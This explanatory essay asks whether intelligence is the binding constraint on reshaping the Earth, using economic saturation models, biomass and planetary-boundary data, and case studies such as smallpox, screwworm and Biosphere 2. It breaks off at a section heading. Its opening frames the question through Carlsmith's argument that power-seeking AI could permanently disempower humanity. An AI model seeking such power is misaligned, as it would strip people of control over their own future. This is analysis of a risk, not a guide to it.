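# Is general intelligence what limits the power to reshape the Earth, and what would AI systems need to gain that power?

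## The claim, and what would make intelligence the binding constraint

General intelligence is the ability to learn, plan, reason and solve problems across many kinds of task. Humans have more of it than any other animal, and they have also altered most of the planet's land. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence often connect these two facts. Some of them expect a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task but still obeys physical law, to have a power over the Earth that humans lack. Humans can clear a forest or dam a river, but they cannot decide what the whole biosphere (all living things, with the land, water and air they inhabit) should look like, bring it into that state and hold it there.

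Whether more intelligence would bring more power to reshape the Earth depends on what limits humans now. They may lack knowledge, machinery, energy, materials, time or the agreement of other people, and more intelligence would help with some of these shortages far more than with others.

### The argument in four steps

1. Cognitive ability gave humans their power over other species and over the land.
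2. That power falls short of a chosen configuration, a state of the Earth's surface that someone specifies in advance, reaches on purpose and then maintains.
3. Cognitive ability much greater than the human kind is possible.
4. So systems with that greater ability could close the gap.

Parts of this claim have been defended more often than the whole. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, addresses the source of human power. Carlsmith gives Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine as examples of things no other species could have made. He credits a cluster of abilities (planning, learning, communicating, deducing, remembering, cooperating) that people exercise on top of the culture and technology they inherit, and he uses "intelligence" as shorthand for the cluster. He argues that greater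 intelligence is possible because machines need not share the brain's limits. The brain has about a hundred billion neurons that fire at most some hundreds of times a second, runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. He adds that ability already varies a good deal among humans and between species, and that by 2021 machines had matched or beaten people at arithmetic, game-playing and image recognition. AI systems have since also solved open problems in mathematics.

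The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) also argues, in *Superintelligence*, a short essay on what will change everything, that humanity owes its position to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth. He writes that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one, and that a new copy of a machine mind can start with everything its predecessors knew. Unlike Carlsmith, he claims that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. If that limit were removed, he thinks, molecular manufacturing, self-replicating space probes and much else could follow quickly.

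The conclusion does not follow from the other premises without this extra claim. Intelligence could have made the difference between humans and chimpanzees without being what limits humans today. Similarly, adding water can let crops grow in a desert but does not help a field that is already flooded.

Carlsmith is more careful here. He concludes only that it is reasonable to expect dramatic effects from agents much more intelligent than people, and he calls the comparison with chimpanzees "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. He also gives the limits of human control over other species as a reason for doubt, because humans are intelligent and still have little control in some cases. In the four-step argument, the same limits are a gap that more intelligence would fill. The limits fit both readings, so choosing between them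 requires looking at where human control fails and why.

| Step in the argument | Sections that test it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive ability gave humans their power | Whether intelligence explains human dominance over other species |
| Human power falls short of a chosen configuration | What humans have changed on Earth, and where their control ends |
| Much greater cognitive ability is possible | What AI systems can do now and what they still lack |
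| Greater ability would close the gap | How far better reasoning can replace data and experiment; How fast automated industry could reproduce itself; The energy, materials and time needed to remake the Earth's surface; Self-copying machines at the scale of cells; Human consent, resistance and dependence |

### Damage, displacement and choice

"Reshaping the Earth" can mean three things that differ greatly in difficulty. Damage means changing the Earth without choosing the result, as people do when they warm the climate by burning coal. Displacement means taking land and energy from others, as farmers do when they turn a forest into fields. Choice means bringing the Earth to a state one has chosen and keeping it there.

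Carlsmith worries that AI systems seeking power could permanently disempower humanity. A system could do this by displacing humans, even if it were no better than they are at steering rainfall or keeping an ecosystem stable. So even with evidence that nobody could reshape the Earth as they chose, much of the risk would remain.

The distance between the grades can be put in numbers. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how strongly a process steers the world by how small a target it hits. Rank every possible outcome by preference. Count the outcomes at least as good as the one the process achieved, and compare that count with the total:

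bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post on the same subject, gives a simple example. Someone who gets the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target made up of the best two. That is a quarter of the outcomes, which counts as 2 bits of optimisation. Each further bit halves the size of the target.

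If each of ten fields can be forest, marsh, pasture or crops, there are 4¹⁰ possible maps, a little over a million. A vandal who only wants the map to differ from today's accepts all but one of these maps, so success counts as about a millionth of a bit. A farmer who wants every field in pasture or crops, and does not mind which, accepts 1,024 maps, so success counts as 10 bits. For a planner who wants one exact map, it counts as 20 bits. If the fields would otherwise reshuffle at random every year, maintaining that exact map for ten years takes 200 bits.

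Real fields do not reshuffle at random, and this affects the measure. Many would drift back to forest if left alone, so a planner who wants forest everywhere may need to do nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore replaces the simple count with the probability that an outcome at least as good would have come about by default. This is an improvement, but it requires knowing the default, and one reader objected below the post that working out the default distribution is the entire problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that difference doesn't depend on the person who wants one.

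Bits also don't show where the steering power came from. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, one reader imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now bring about far more than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Another reader imagines a vast intelligence on a computer with sensors and a power supply but no internet connection, human contact or robot arm. It steers nothing because it lacks an actuator, which is anything that turns a decision into physical change, such as an excavator, a chemical plant or a hired person.

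Yudkowsky had said in the same discussion that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits of optimization power in an arbitrary domain; he defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Carlsmith also keeps optimization power out of his definition, and uses the word to mean being better at planning, learning and deducing. In that sense, the claim could turn out false. If "intelligence" meant success at hitting small targets, it would be true by definition that enough of it closes the gap, and we would learn nothing about machines or forests.

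### A test for the binding constraint

Economists have a name for the input that is really in short supply. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advised governments of poor countries to look for the most binding constraint on growth and work on that one first. Applied to intelligence, the test runs as follows. Write the result Y as a function of its inputs. For each input x, ask by what percentage Y would rise if x rose by 1% and everything else stayed put:

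elasticity of x = (∂Y/∂x) × (x/Y)

The binding constraint is the input with the largest elasticity, meaning the one for which a 1% increase would most increase the power to reshape the Earth. Percentages are the right basis for comparison because intelligence and excavators have no common unit.

Suppose that output depends on intelligence, I, and physical capacity, P, in this way:

output = 1 / (0.5/I + 0.5/P)

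When both inputs equal 1, output is also 1. If P stays at 1 while I grows, 0.5/I approaches zero and 0.5/P stays at 0.5, so output approaches 1/0.5, or 2. Even unlimited intelligence can therefore at most double output while P is fixed.

| Intelligence, with P = 1 | Output | Gain from 1% more intelligence | Gain from 1% more physical capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.91% | 0.09% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
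| 10 | 1.82 | 0.09% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.01% | 0.99% |
| unlimited | 2.00 | 0% | 1% |

Intelligence is the binding constraint only while I is smaller than P. If a species raises I from 0.1 to 1, its output grows five and a half times, and its historians would be right to credit intelligence. Raising I from 10 to 100 adds only 9%. So under the same formula, the premise about the human past can be true even if the conclusion about superintelligence is false.

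### Intelligence saturation

The example is a special case of a model that the computer scientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu built to settle an argument between their two professions. Computer scientists tend to expect explosive growth from AI, economists something milder. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, split the economy into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector consists of effectors, things like an arm or the shovel of an excavator that can alter the world. Intelligence makes the use of effectors less wasteful. Once the waste has gone, more intelligence has nothing left to improve. Their formula is

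Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight on the physical side and ρ expresses how easily one input can stand in for the other. Setting τ to 0.5 and ρ to −1 gives the worked example.

If ρ is negative, the two inputs are complements, and with P fixed, output levels off at τ^(1/ρ) times P however fast AI improves. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation and think it is a reason to doubt that a technological singularity will happen. They point out that building a car takes steel, rubber and energy as well as intelligence. If ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes and output has no ceiling. They think the inputs are more likely to be complements.

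A negative ρ mathematically implies a ceiling on output, but the ceiling's height depends on τ and ρ, whose values are uncertain. The paper's baseline sets τ to 0.20 and ρ to −0.67, which puts the ceiling at about 11 times the output of an economy where both inputs equal 1. That τ was chosen to illustrate a particular path of wages. The paper takes ρ from estimates of how well capital replaces labour in American manufacturing, since nobody has measured it directly for intelligence and physical work. The paper also runs the model with ρ at −0.1. The inputs are still complements and output still saturates, but the ceiling is nearly ten million times the starting point. A thousandfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by about 10 in the baseline and by about 160 with ρ at −0.1. Returns to intelligence could therefore saturate whether AI barely changes the world or changes it beyond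 recognition.

Their evidence does not narrow this down much. They cite research productivity falling by 8 to 10% a year, and a Danish study in which workers with chatbots saved about 3% of their time. The fall could equally mean that the easy discoveries have already been made, which is a different obstacle from a shortage of effectors. The chatbots in the Danish study were much weaker than the systems of late 2026.

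In a related model, the economist Benjamin Jones divides research and development into many tasks, some for machines and some for people, and assumes that each laboratory spends its budget to best effect. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, shows that the elasticity of progress with respect to machine intelligence then equals the share of the budget that goes to machines, a quantity that people can look up. In the United States and other rich countries, roughly a third of research spending goes on things other than labour, so a 1% improvement in machines would speed up progress by at most about a third of 1%.

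To estimate the effect of large improvements, Jones has to assume how badly the slow tasks hold up the rest. With fairly strong bottlenecks (a parameter of −1 in his model, comparable to the worked example), machines that were infinitely good at every task machines now do would speed up progress only 2.25 times. If AI can perform just half of those tasks, and microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings do the rest, the figure drops to 1.44. If infinitely good machines also took over 25% of the tasks people do now, the upper limit would rise to 4 times, and at 90% it would be 225 times.

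These numbers are upper limits per dollar of research at a given moment, and they assume infinite ability, which no real system has. They still suggest that adding intelligence to tasks it already does well gains surprisingly little, and that most of the gain comes from extending it to the tasks that were holding up the rest. How many of the tasks in reshaping a landscape could be solved by better thinking is an empirical question, and the answer for irrigation will differ from the answer for pure mathematics.

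### Machines held fixed, and machines that intelligence can build

So far, P has been fixed. The question "is intelligence the bottleneck?" can mean two things, and people who seem to disagree about the answer are often answering different questions. The first is how much an increase in intelligence would achieve with today's machines, power plants and laboratories. The second is how much it would achieve over years or decades if it were used to build more and better machines.

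Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that we speak of the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists do of the marginal returns to labour or land. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. He thinks shortages of other things will severely limit very intelligent AI in the short run. Over time, he expects it to find ways around more and more of these shortages, for instance by designing an experiment in a dish that replaces one on live animals, though it will still be bound by physical laws.

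The worked example can be extended to show how the advantage of greater intelligence grows over time. Suppose that a society reinvests a fixed share of its output in machinery, that intelligence keeps pace with the machinery at no cost, and that both double every 20 years. After a century, it has 32 times the machines and 32 times the output. If it instead had unlimited intelligence from the start, each machine would yield twice as much, so twice as much would go into new machines, and the stock would double every 10 years. After a century, it would have 1,024 times the original number of machines and 2,048 times the original output. Its advantage in output would have grown from a factor of two to a factor of 64.

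Kording and Marinescu hold physical capacity fixed because it grows slowly compared with how fast AI prices fall. By their figures, capital input in the United States grew 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, doubling about every 21 years, while the price of a given AI task was halving roughly every six months. The stock of machinery therefore changes little over two or three years, but it changes a great deal over fifty, and it would change more if AI shortened the doubling time of industry itself. They also allow that technical progress may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which raises ρ and therefore the ceiling, even if nobody builds more machines.

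Some inputs are fixed, such as the sunlight that reaches the Earth's orbit and the number of copper atoms in the crust, though clever engineering can waste less of either. Others, such as machines, power stations and measuring instruments, can be built, given time and other machines. Human cooperation belongs to neither group, since an AI system might win it, buy it or meet organised refusal. We therefore need to know whether each shortage is fixed or buildable before we can infer anything about the long run from the static ceiling. In the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a reader who thinks Amodei too cautious asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way around most of his bottlenecks, when AI might apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilization has ever spent on any topic. The scepticism is fair, but nobody can be confident that a way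 around exists either, and a large amount of thought spent on a problem is no evidence that it has a solution.

It is also unclear what counts as a power that humans lack, because human knowledge and industry are still growing. Given several more centuries, people might achieve states of the Earth that seem out of reach now, and superintelligence would then only have brought them about sooner. Bostrom's phrase "rate-limiting" is about speed. So is Amodei's best-known forecast, that AI could deliver in 5 to 10 years the progress in biology that humans would otherwise have made over the next 50 to 100.

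How long the work takes can still determine whether it succeeds. Land has to be maintained in its chosen state, and if an invasive insect crosses a continent in five years while the people in charge take twenty to develop a response, they will never keep the land as they want it, even given centuries. A faster rival can also take the land first. And having centuries would help only if each generation still wanted what earlier generations had planned.

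## What humans have changed on Earth, and where their control ends

By weight, almost all of the world's mammals are people and their animals. According to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), humans account for 36% of mammal weight, livestock and pets for 59%, and wild species, from deer to whales, for the remaining 5%. Cattle alone weigh more than all humans, and dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

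Humans weigh about 398 million tonnes in total, based on 7.95 billion people at an average of 50 kilograms, children included. For livestock, researchers multiply national head counts by typical weights in each region. Wild mammals are much harder to estimate because population reports exist for only about 6% of wild land species, and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model. Critics instead worked up from local population densities. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, repeated that calculation and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species, which they consider unreasonably high. Their own estimate for all wild land mammals is a little over 20 million tonnes. But even at 55 million tonnes on land, wild species would make up less than a tenth of total mammal weight.

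This dominance is recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*, published in 2025 by Greenspoon's group, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals combined. According to the Weizmann Institute's account of the same work, wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals have grown to about 1,100 million. Estimates for earlier periods are less certain. Our World in Data reports that wild mammal biomass fell by roughly 85% over the last 100,000 years, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored the uncertainty in the prehistoric baseline.

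### Living mass and built mass

Mammals are a tiny part of life by mass, though. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of all living things, counting only their carbon so that water content would not distort the comparison. The total is about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants hold about 450 billion tonnes, bacteria 70 billion and all animals together 2 billion. Humans hold 0.06 billion, about 0.01% of the total, and livestock 0.1 billion.

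The plant figure is fairly reliable, because forest surveys and satellite measurements agree to within about 20%. The bacterial figure could be wrong by a factor of ten, because about 90% of that mass lies deep underground, in aquifers and beneath the seafloor, where few people have taken samples. So humans have barely measured a large part of the biosphere, let alone changed it.

Humans have influenced plants far more than humanity's total mass would suggest. Bar-On and colleagues report that plant mass has fallen by about half since before civilization. Crops, the plants whose species and location people control most closely, make up only about 2% of what remains. That share somewhat understates the extent of farming, because farmers harvest most crops within a year of sowing them, while trees accumulate wood for decades. Even so, far more plant mass has disappeared than crops have replaced.

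The things people have made now weigh about as much as all living things. Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, added up the solid objects that people have made and still use, mostly concrete, gravel, brick and asphalt. They estimated that this total would overtake the dry weight of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020, give or take six years. In 1900 it was 3% of that weight. Including demolished buildings and other waste moves the crossover to 2013, while counting the water in living things moves it to 2037. The estimates exclude soil and rock that miners dig up and leave unused.

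A newer estimate in *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) is also about a trillion tonnes. Buildings make up roughly half of it and transport infrastructure a third. Everything movable, including vehicles, ships, machines and furniture, makes up about 1.6%, or 17 billion tonnes. The uncertainty is more than a factor of three for most categories. The movable share includes most of what can alter the rest of the world, such as the excavators and trucks that help move some 320 billion tonnes of rock and soil a year. Galbraith and colleagues note that this appears to be about ten times what all natural surface processes move.

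### Plant growth and farmland

Biomass is a stock. Ecologists also measure how much of each year's new plant growth people take, a share they call human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP:

HANPP = growth of the natural vegetation − growth left in the ecosystem after harvest

Suppose the plants on a hectare of land would add 10 tonnes of carbon a year as natural forest, but add only 7 as a wheat field. The farmer harvests 5 of those 7 tonnes, which leaves 2 for everything else that lives there. HANPP is then 8 tonnes, or 80% of the natural growth. Three of those 8 tonnes feed nobody, because replacing the forest with wheat prevented that growth.

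Researchers have to model what would grow without people, because nobody can observe it. In *Breaching planetary boundaries*, Stenzel, Ben Uri and colleagues (2025) simulated the world's vegetation for every year since 1600 on a half-degree grid, with squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. They combined HANPP with a measure of ecological disruption and set local limits by comparing both with independent signs of ecosystem health. By these limits, people have exceeded the local limit on 60% of the world's land, and 38% is at high risk of degradation.

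The global percentage depends heavily on method. Globaïa's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026), a companion website to an annual assessment called the Planetary Health Check, gives HANPP as 21%. Arcadia Foundation's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) reports 30% for the previous year's assessment. People's share of plant growth can't have fallen by nearly a third in a year, so nearly all of the difference must come from a change in the calculation.

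Farmland is easier to measure, since governments report it to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It covers about 4.8 billion hectares, a little over a third of all land. About a third of this farmland is cropland, and the rest is pasture. The pasture figure is less reliable because countries define grazing land differently, and some of it is dry range where a few animals graze each year.

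### The planetary boundaries

The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) publishes the most widely used summary of damage to the Earth system. It tracks nine processes, measures each by one or two quantities, and sets boundaries based on conditions during the Holocene, the stable period of about 11,700 years in which farming and cities arose. According to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), seven of the nine processes are past their boundaries. The readings below come from Globaïa, and the risk zones come from *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

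| Process | What scientists measure | 2026 reading | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air; extra heating | 426 parts per million; 3.1 watts per square metre | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species a year; HANPP | 100; 21% | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen and phosphorus that people add | 165 and 18.2 million tonnes a year | High risk |
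| Novel entities, such as plastics and synthetic chemicals | Whether safety testing keeps up with release | No single number | High risk |
| Land system change | Forest remaining, as a fraction of the original | 0.64 | Increasing risk |
| Freshwater change | Share of land with disturbed river flow; with disturbed soil moisture | 22.6%; 22% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of seawater with aragonite, a mineral in shells and corals | 2.85 | Increasing risk |
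| Aerosol loading | Difference in haze between the hemispheres | 0.06 | Safe |
| Ozone depletion | Thickness of the ozone layer | 286 Dobson units | Safe |

Setting a planetary boundary takes judgement as well as measurement. Stenzel and colleagues say that finding a planetary threshold for their own measures still needs research. A global average can also hide local harm; haze over South Asia, for example, is well past the safe level. The direction of change is less disputable. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports from the same assessment that all seven breached boundaries are at their worst levels on record. Only ozone and aerosols improved over the past decade.

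Most of these changes belong to the first two of the three grades, damage, displacement and choice. Ocean acidification and the extinctions are damage, since nobody set out to cause them. The figures for livestock, crops and HANPP mostly measure displacement, and the farmers mostly got the food they wanted.

People decided where each building should stand and what should grow in each wheat field, and they maintain both. But nobody chose the combined effect of these decisions. A farmer chooses a crop, and nitrogen ends up in the river as an unintended result. The world's plant mass halved as a side effect of millions of separate decisions to clear a particular piece of ground.

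### Eight deliberate attempts

Projects in which people set out to achieve a specific result help show where control ends. The table lists eight, with a judgment of what held each one back. "Knowledge" means nobody knew a method that would work, "machinery" includes factories and equipment, "coordination" means getting the necessary people to act together or agree, and "desire" means too few people wanted the result.

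| Attempt | Aim | Result | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | End the disease worldwide | Last natural case in 1977 | Coordination |
| Rinderpest, a cattle plague | End the disease worldwide | Last known outbreak in 2001 | Coordination; knowledge, until a heat-stable vaccine existed |
| Polio | End the disease worldwide by 2000 | Wild virus still circulates in Pakistan and Afghanistan | Coordination; some knowledge |
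| Screwworm, a flesh-eating fly | Clear it from North America and hold a line in Panama | Cleared by 2006; back in Mexico by 2024 | Machinery and coordination |
| Rats on islands | Remove every rat | Success on South Georgia, failure on Henderson Island | Money and coordination; knowledge on some tropical islands |
| Rabbits in Australia | Stop their spread, then suppress them | Large but temporary reductions | Desire at first, then knowledge |
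| Biosphere 2 | Keep eight people alive in a sealed ecosystem for two years | Oxygen ran low and many species died out | Knowledge |
| Ozone layer | Stop its destruction and let it recover | Slow, incomplete recovery | Knowledge, then coordination; now time |

### Diseases and rats

Edward Jenner tested a smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the World Health Organization began its intensified eradication programme in 1967. For most of the 171 years in between, people had a working vaccine but no organisation that could get it to everyone who needed it. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal carriers, its rash made cases easy to find, and the vaccine left a scar that let health workers check who had received it.

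Good ideas still saved a lot of labour. In eastern Nigeria in late 1966, the American doctor William Foege had too little smallpox vaccine for everyone, so his team traced each case and vaccinated the people around it. This stopped outbreaks without mass vaccination, and the worldwide programme adopted the method. The worldwide campaign cost about $300 million. It also needed the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate during the Cold War, and doctors to reach villages in war zones.

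Africa's 1962–1976 campaign against rinderpest, a cattle disease, stopped slightly too early. By about 1960, Walter Plowright's laboratory in Kenya had a cheap vaccine that protected cattle for life. Teams vaccinated tens of millions of animals and nearly cleared the continent, but they left a few infected pockets in remote areas. Governments then cut back on vaccination, and in the early 1980s the disease spread across Africa again. Part of the remaining problem was that the vaccine spoiled without refrigeration. Jeffrey Mariner and his colleagues developed a version that lasted for weeks in the heat, and herders trained by the programme carried it to places where government vets could not go. In 2011, the responsible international bodies declared the world free of the disease.

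Polio has been harder to eradicate, partly because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices it. When governments agreed in 1988 to eradicate polio, it was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year. Confirmed cases from the wild virus fell to 6 in 2021 but rose to 99 in 2024. The vaccine works and money has been available for decades, but health workers can't reach every child. The Taliban have for years restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan. In Pakistan, militants have murdered vaccinators, and the CIA deepened local suspicion by using a sham vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden.

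The polio campaign has also made mistakes of judgement. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread among unvaccinated people and, over time, regain its ability to paralyse. In 2016, health authorities withdrew the type 2 part of the vaccine everywhere at once, since type 2 polio no longer existed in the wild. They expected to contain the remaining vaccine-derived virus, but it spread among children who lacked immunity and has since paralysed more than 3,000 of them. Better forecasts might well have prevented much of this, but they would not have got vaccinators into homes in Kandahar.

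Removing rats from an island is a smaller job of the same kind. Helicopters drop poison bait over all the ground, because one surviving pair can restart the population. On South Georgia, in the far South Atlantic, a charity baited about 1,000 square kilometres between 2011 and 2015 for around £10 million, and in 2018 it announced that the rats were gone. Glaciers had divided the rats into separate populations, so the team could clear one area at a time. On Henderson Island in the Pacific, a similar operation in 2011 killed all but several dozen rats, and the survivors repopulated the island. Tropical islands are harder because land crabs eat the bait and rats can find other food all year.

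On Lord Howe Island, off Australia, local opposition caused the delay. Planning began around 2001, but some of the few hundred residents objected to poison falling near their homes, and only a narrow majority voted for the plan in 2015. Baiting took place in 2019, although the method had been ready for most of the time since planning began.

All these targets are easier to achieve than most other changes people might want to make to the biosphere, because they have a clear endpoint. Once the last virus or rat is gone, the new state lasts with little further effort beyond watching for new arrivals.

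### Holding a line against the screwworm

The screwworm fly lays its eggs in the wounds of cattle, deer and sometimes people, and the larvae eat living flesh. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, saw that the fly was vulnerable because females usually mate only once. If factories could breed flies, sterilise them with radiation and release enough of them, most wild females would mate with a sterile male and produce no offspring.

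His reasoning fits in one line. Let W be the number of wild females, S the number of sterile males in each release, and suppose that wild males are as numerous as wild females and that the population would otherwise grow fivefold every generation. Then

next generation = 5W × W/(W + S)

With a million wild females and nine million sterile males, only one mating in ten is fertile, so the next generation has 500,000 females. Another release of the same size outnumbers the wild males 18 to 1, so an even smaller share of matings is fertile. With the same release each generation, the number of females falls to about 132,000, then 9,500, then 50, after which the expected number is below one.

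It also fails abruptly if the factory is too small. In this model, the population shrinks only when S is more than four times W. If the fly spreads until there are three million wild females, the population grows by a quarter each generation despite the same nine million sterile males. No improvement in the theory can stop that growth unless someone breeds more flies or targets their release better.

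The method cleared the fly from Curaçao within months in 1954. Campaigns then pushed it out of the United States, Mexico and Central America, and from 2006 a joint American and Panamanian programme held it at the Darién jungle by releasing sterile flies every week. People chose this outcome and achieved it on the scale of a continent. Maintenance cost little compared with the losses it prevented, which may have made it easy to neglect. Mexico's large fly factory, which could breed up to 500 million a week, closed in the early 2010s and left the region with a Panamanian plant that can breed at most around 100 million.

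In 2023, cases in Panama rose from about 25 a year to more than 6,500. The fly moved north through Central America, helped by smugglers who trucked infested cattle past inspectors, and reached southern Mexico in November 2024. In September 2025, Mexican authorities found a case less than 70 miles from Texas. Every government involved understood the seventy-year-old method, but they had too few fly factories and too little control over cattle traffic. A new factory takes longer to build than the fly took to cross Central America.

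### Repairing the ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up and destroy that ozone. British scientists in Antarctica reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer in 1985. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors, so a sharper analyst could have found the hole sooner with the existing data.

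Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined its ban on CFCs. It helped that a few companies made most of the CFCs and could sell substitutes. PIK and Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) credits the ban for the ozone layer's recovery, but Sangomla reports that the recovery has slowed and that ozone remains below its mid-20th-century level. The ozone overhead, at 286 Dobson units, would form a layer 2.86 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C.

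The ozone layer is recovering because people largely stopped producing CFCs, which lets natural chemistry restore the ozone. CFCs already in the air take decades to break down, and no treaty can speed that up. Limiting climate change requires a similar decision about fossil fuels, but far more people and industries depend on them than ever depended on CFCs, and more would lose from the change.

### Rabbits and a sealed world

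In 1859, Thomas Austin, a landowner near Geelong, released about two dozen rabbits for sport. At that stage, the obstacle to keeping Australia free of rabbits was that Austin and his neighbours wanted them. Within fifty years, the rabbits had spread over most of the land that suited them. Western Australia built a fence more than 1,800 kilometres long, but rabbits were already on the far side when workers finished it in 1907.

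Scientists had much more success in 1950, when they released myxoma virus, which causes a rabbit disease from South America. It killed over 99% of the rabbits it infected at first, and the population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million in two years. Then the virus and the rabbits both evolved. Milder strains spread better because infected rabbits lived longer and had more time to pass them on, and the rabbits that survived had resistant young. In one area, the death rate from a standard strain fell from about 90% to about 25% within seven years. A second virus, which escaped from an island test site in 1995, also killed most rabbits in the dry regions, but rabbits developed resistance to it too. Australia still has well over 100 million rabbits.

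Nobody knows how to remove every rabbit from a continent while sparing the other wildlife, so it is fair to say that what is missing here is knowledge. It is less clear whether thinking alone could supply the method. Biologists in 1950 could have predicted that rabbits would evolve resistance, and some did expect it, but that prediction would not have told them how to make a virus that rabbits can't adapt to. Anyone developing such a virus would have to test it on real rabbits, perhaps over many generations.

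Of the eight attempts, only Biosphere 2 tried to specify a whole ecosystem. Its builders enclosed 1.27 hectares of Arizona under glass and steel, with a small rainforest, an ocean, a desert and a farm. Eight people moved in for two years in September 1991. Over the next sixteen months, oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, which is like living at over 3,000 metres, and the managers had to pump more in. Most of the vertebrate species and all the pollinating insects died out, while ants and cockroaches flourished. The crew grew most of their food but went hungry for much of the time.

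The oxygen loss was puzzling at first. The builders had made the soil very rich so that crops would grow, and microbes in it were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. But carbon dioxide in the air was rising too little to account for the loss. Geochemists eventually found the missing carbon in the walls, where carbon dioxide had reacted with the bare concrete. The chemistry was ordinary, and a more careful accounting of carbon before the doors closed could probably have caught the problem. The collapse of the animal populations would have been harder to foresee, because it depended on which species ate, crowded out or pollinated which others under conditions that no one had observed.

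Biosphere 2 had nearly every advantage except knowledge. Its backers spent well over $100 million on an area smaller than two football pitches, no rival group lived inside, and an outside power plant supplied energy for heating, cooling and pumps. If a lack of knowledge was the obstacle in the one case where people tried to run a whole small world, that is evidence that intelligence would matter for the most ambitious projects.

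### How often intelligence alone would have helped

Here, "intelligence alone" means better reasoning from the information people had, with the same budgets, equipment and politics. Of the eight attempts, smallpox, rinderpest, ozone and the better island campaigns succeeded or are well on the way to success. Smarter planners might have finished these four earlier, perhaps by decades for rinderpest, but the result would have been the same. Of the other four, Biosphere 2 would probably have gone noticeably better with smarter planners, at least for oxygen. Rabbits are a doubtful case. For polio and the screwworm's return, more intelligence would have helped a little without removing the main obstacle.

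That makes one probable case and one possible case out of eight. If both counted and the eight were a random sample of all large attempts to control nature, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 3% to 65%, which is too wide to settle much. The sample is also not random, because these are famous cases with a clear goal and a clear ending, the kind historians tend to write about.

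The selection also leaves out the failures for which intelligence would matter most, so it understates how important inventors were. People rarely launch a billion-dollar programme without some idea of how to do the job, so ventures that nobody could work out how to begin, such as giving the Sahara steady rainfall, are never recorded as failures. In the attempts that are recorded, someone has usually solved the intellectual problem already, and the remaining task is to carry out the plan. Before Knipling thought of using sterile flies, lack of knowledge was what limited screwworm control, and money for more inspectors would have done little.

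It may also be wrong to treat politics as fixed. A much more intelligent planner might have won over the Taliban, or designed a polio vaccine that needed no house-to-house visits, and then coordination would not have been an obstacle separate from intelligence. These cases don't rule that out, since all the planners in them were human. But they give some reason for caution, because Pakistani parents who refused the vaccine had usually heard the arguments for it many times, and some had good reason to distrust the people making them.

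## Whether intelligence explains human dominance over other species

Eight projects run by humans cannot show why humans, rather than some other animal, developed vaccines and fly factories. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about which of the abilities that Carlsmith groups together as intelligence mattered most. If humans became dominant because they reasoned better as individuals, a machine that reasons better still should gain even more power. If they became dominant by building up knowledge over thousands of years, or by working together in large numbers, better reasoning alone may add much less power.

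### Reasoning, inheritance and cooperation

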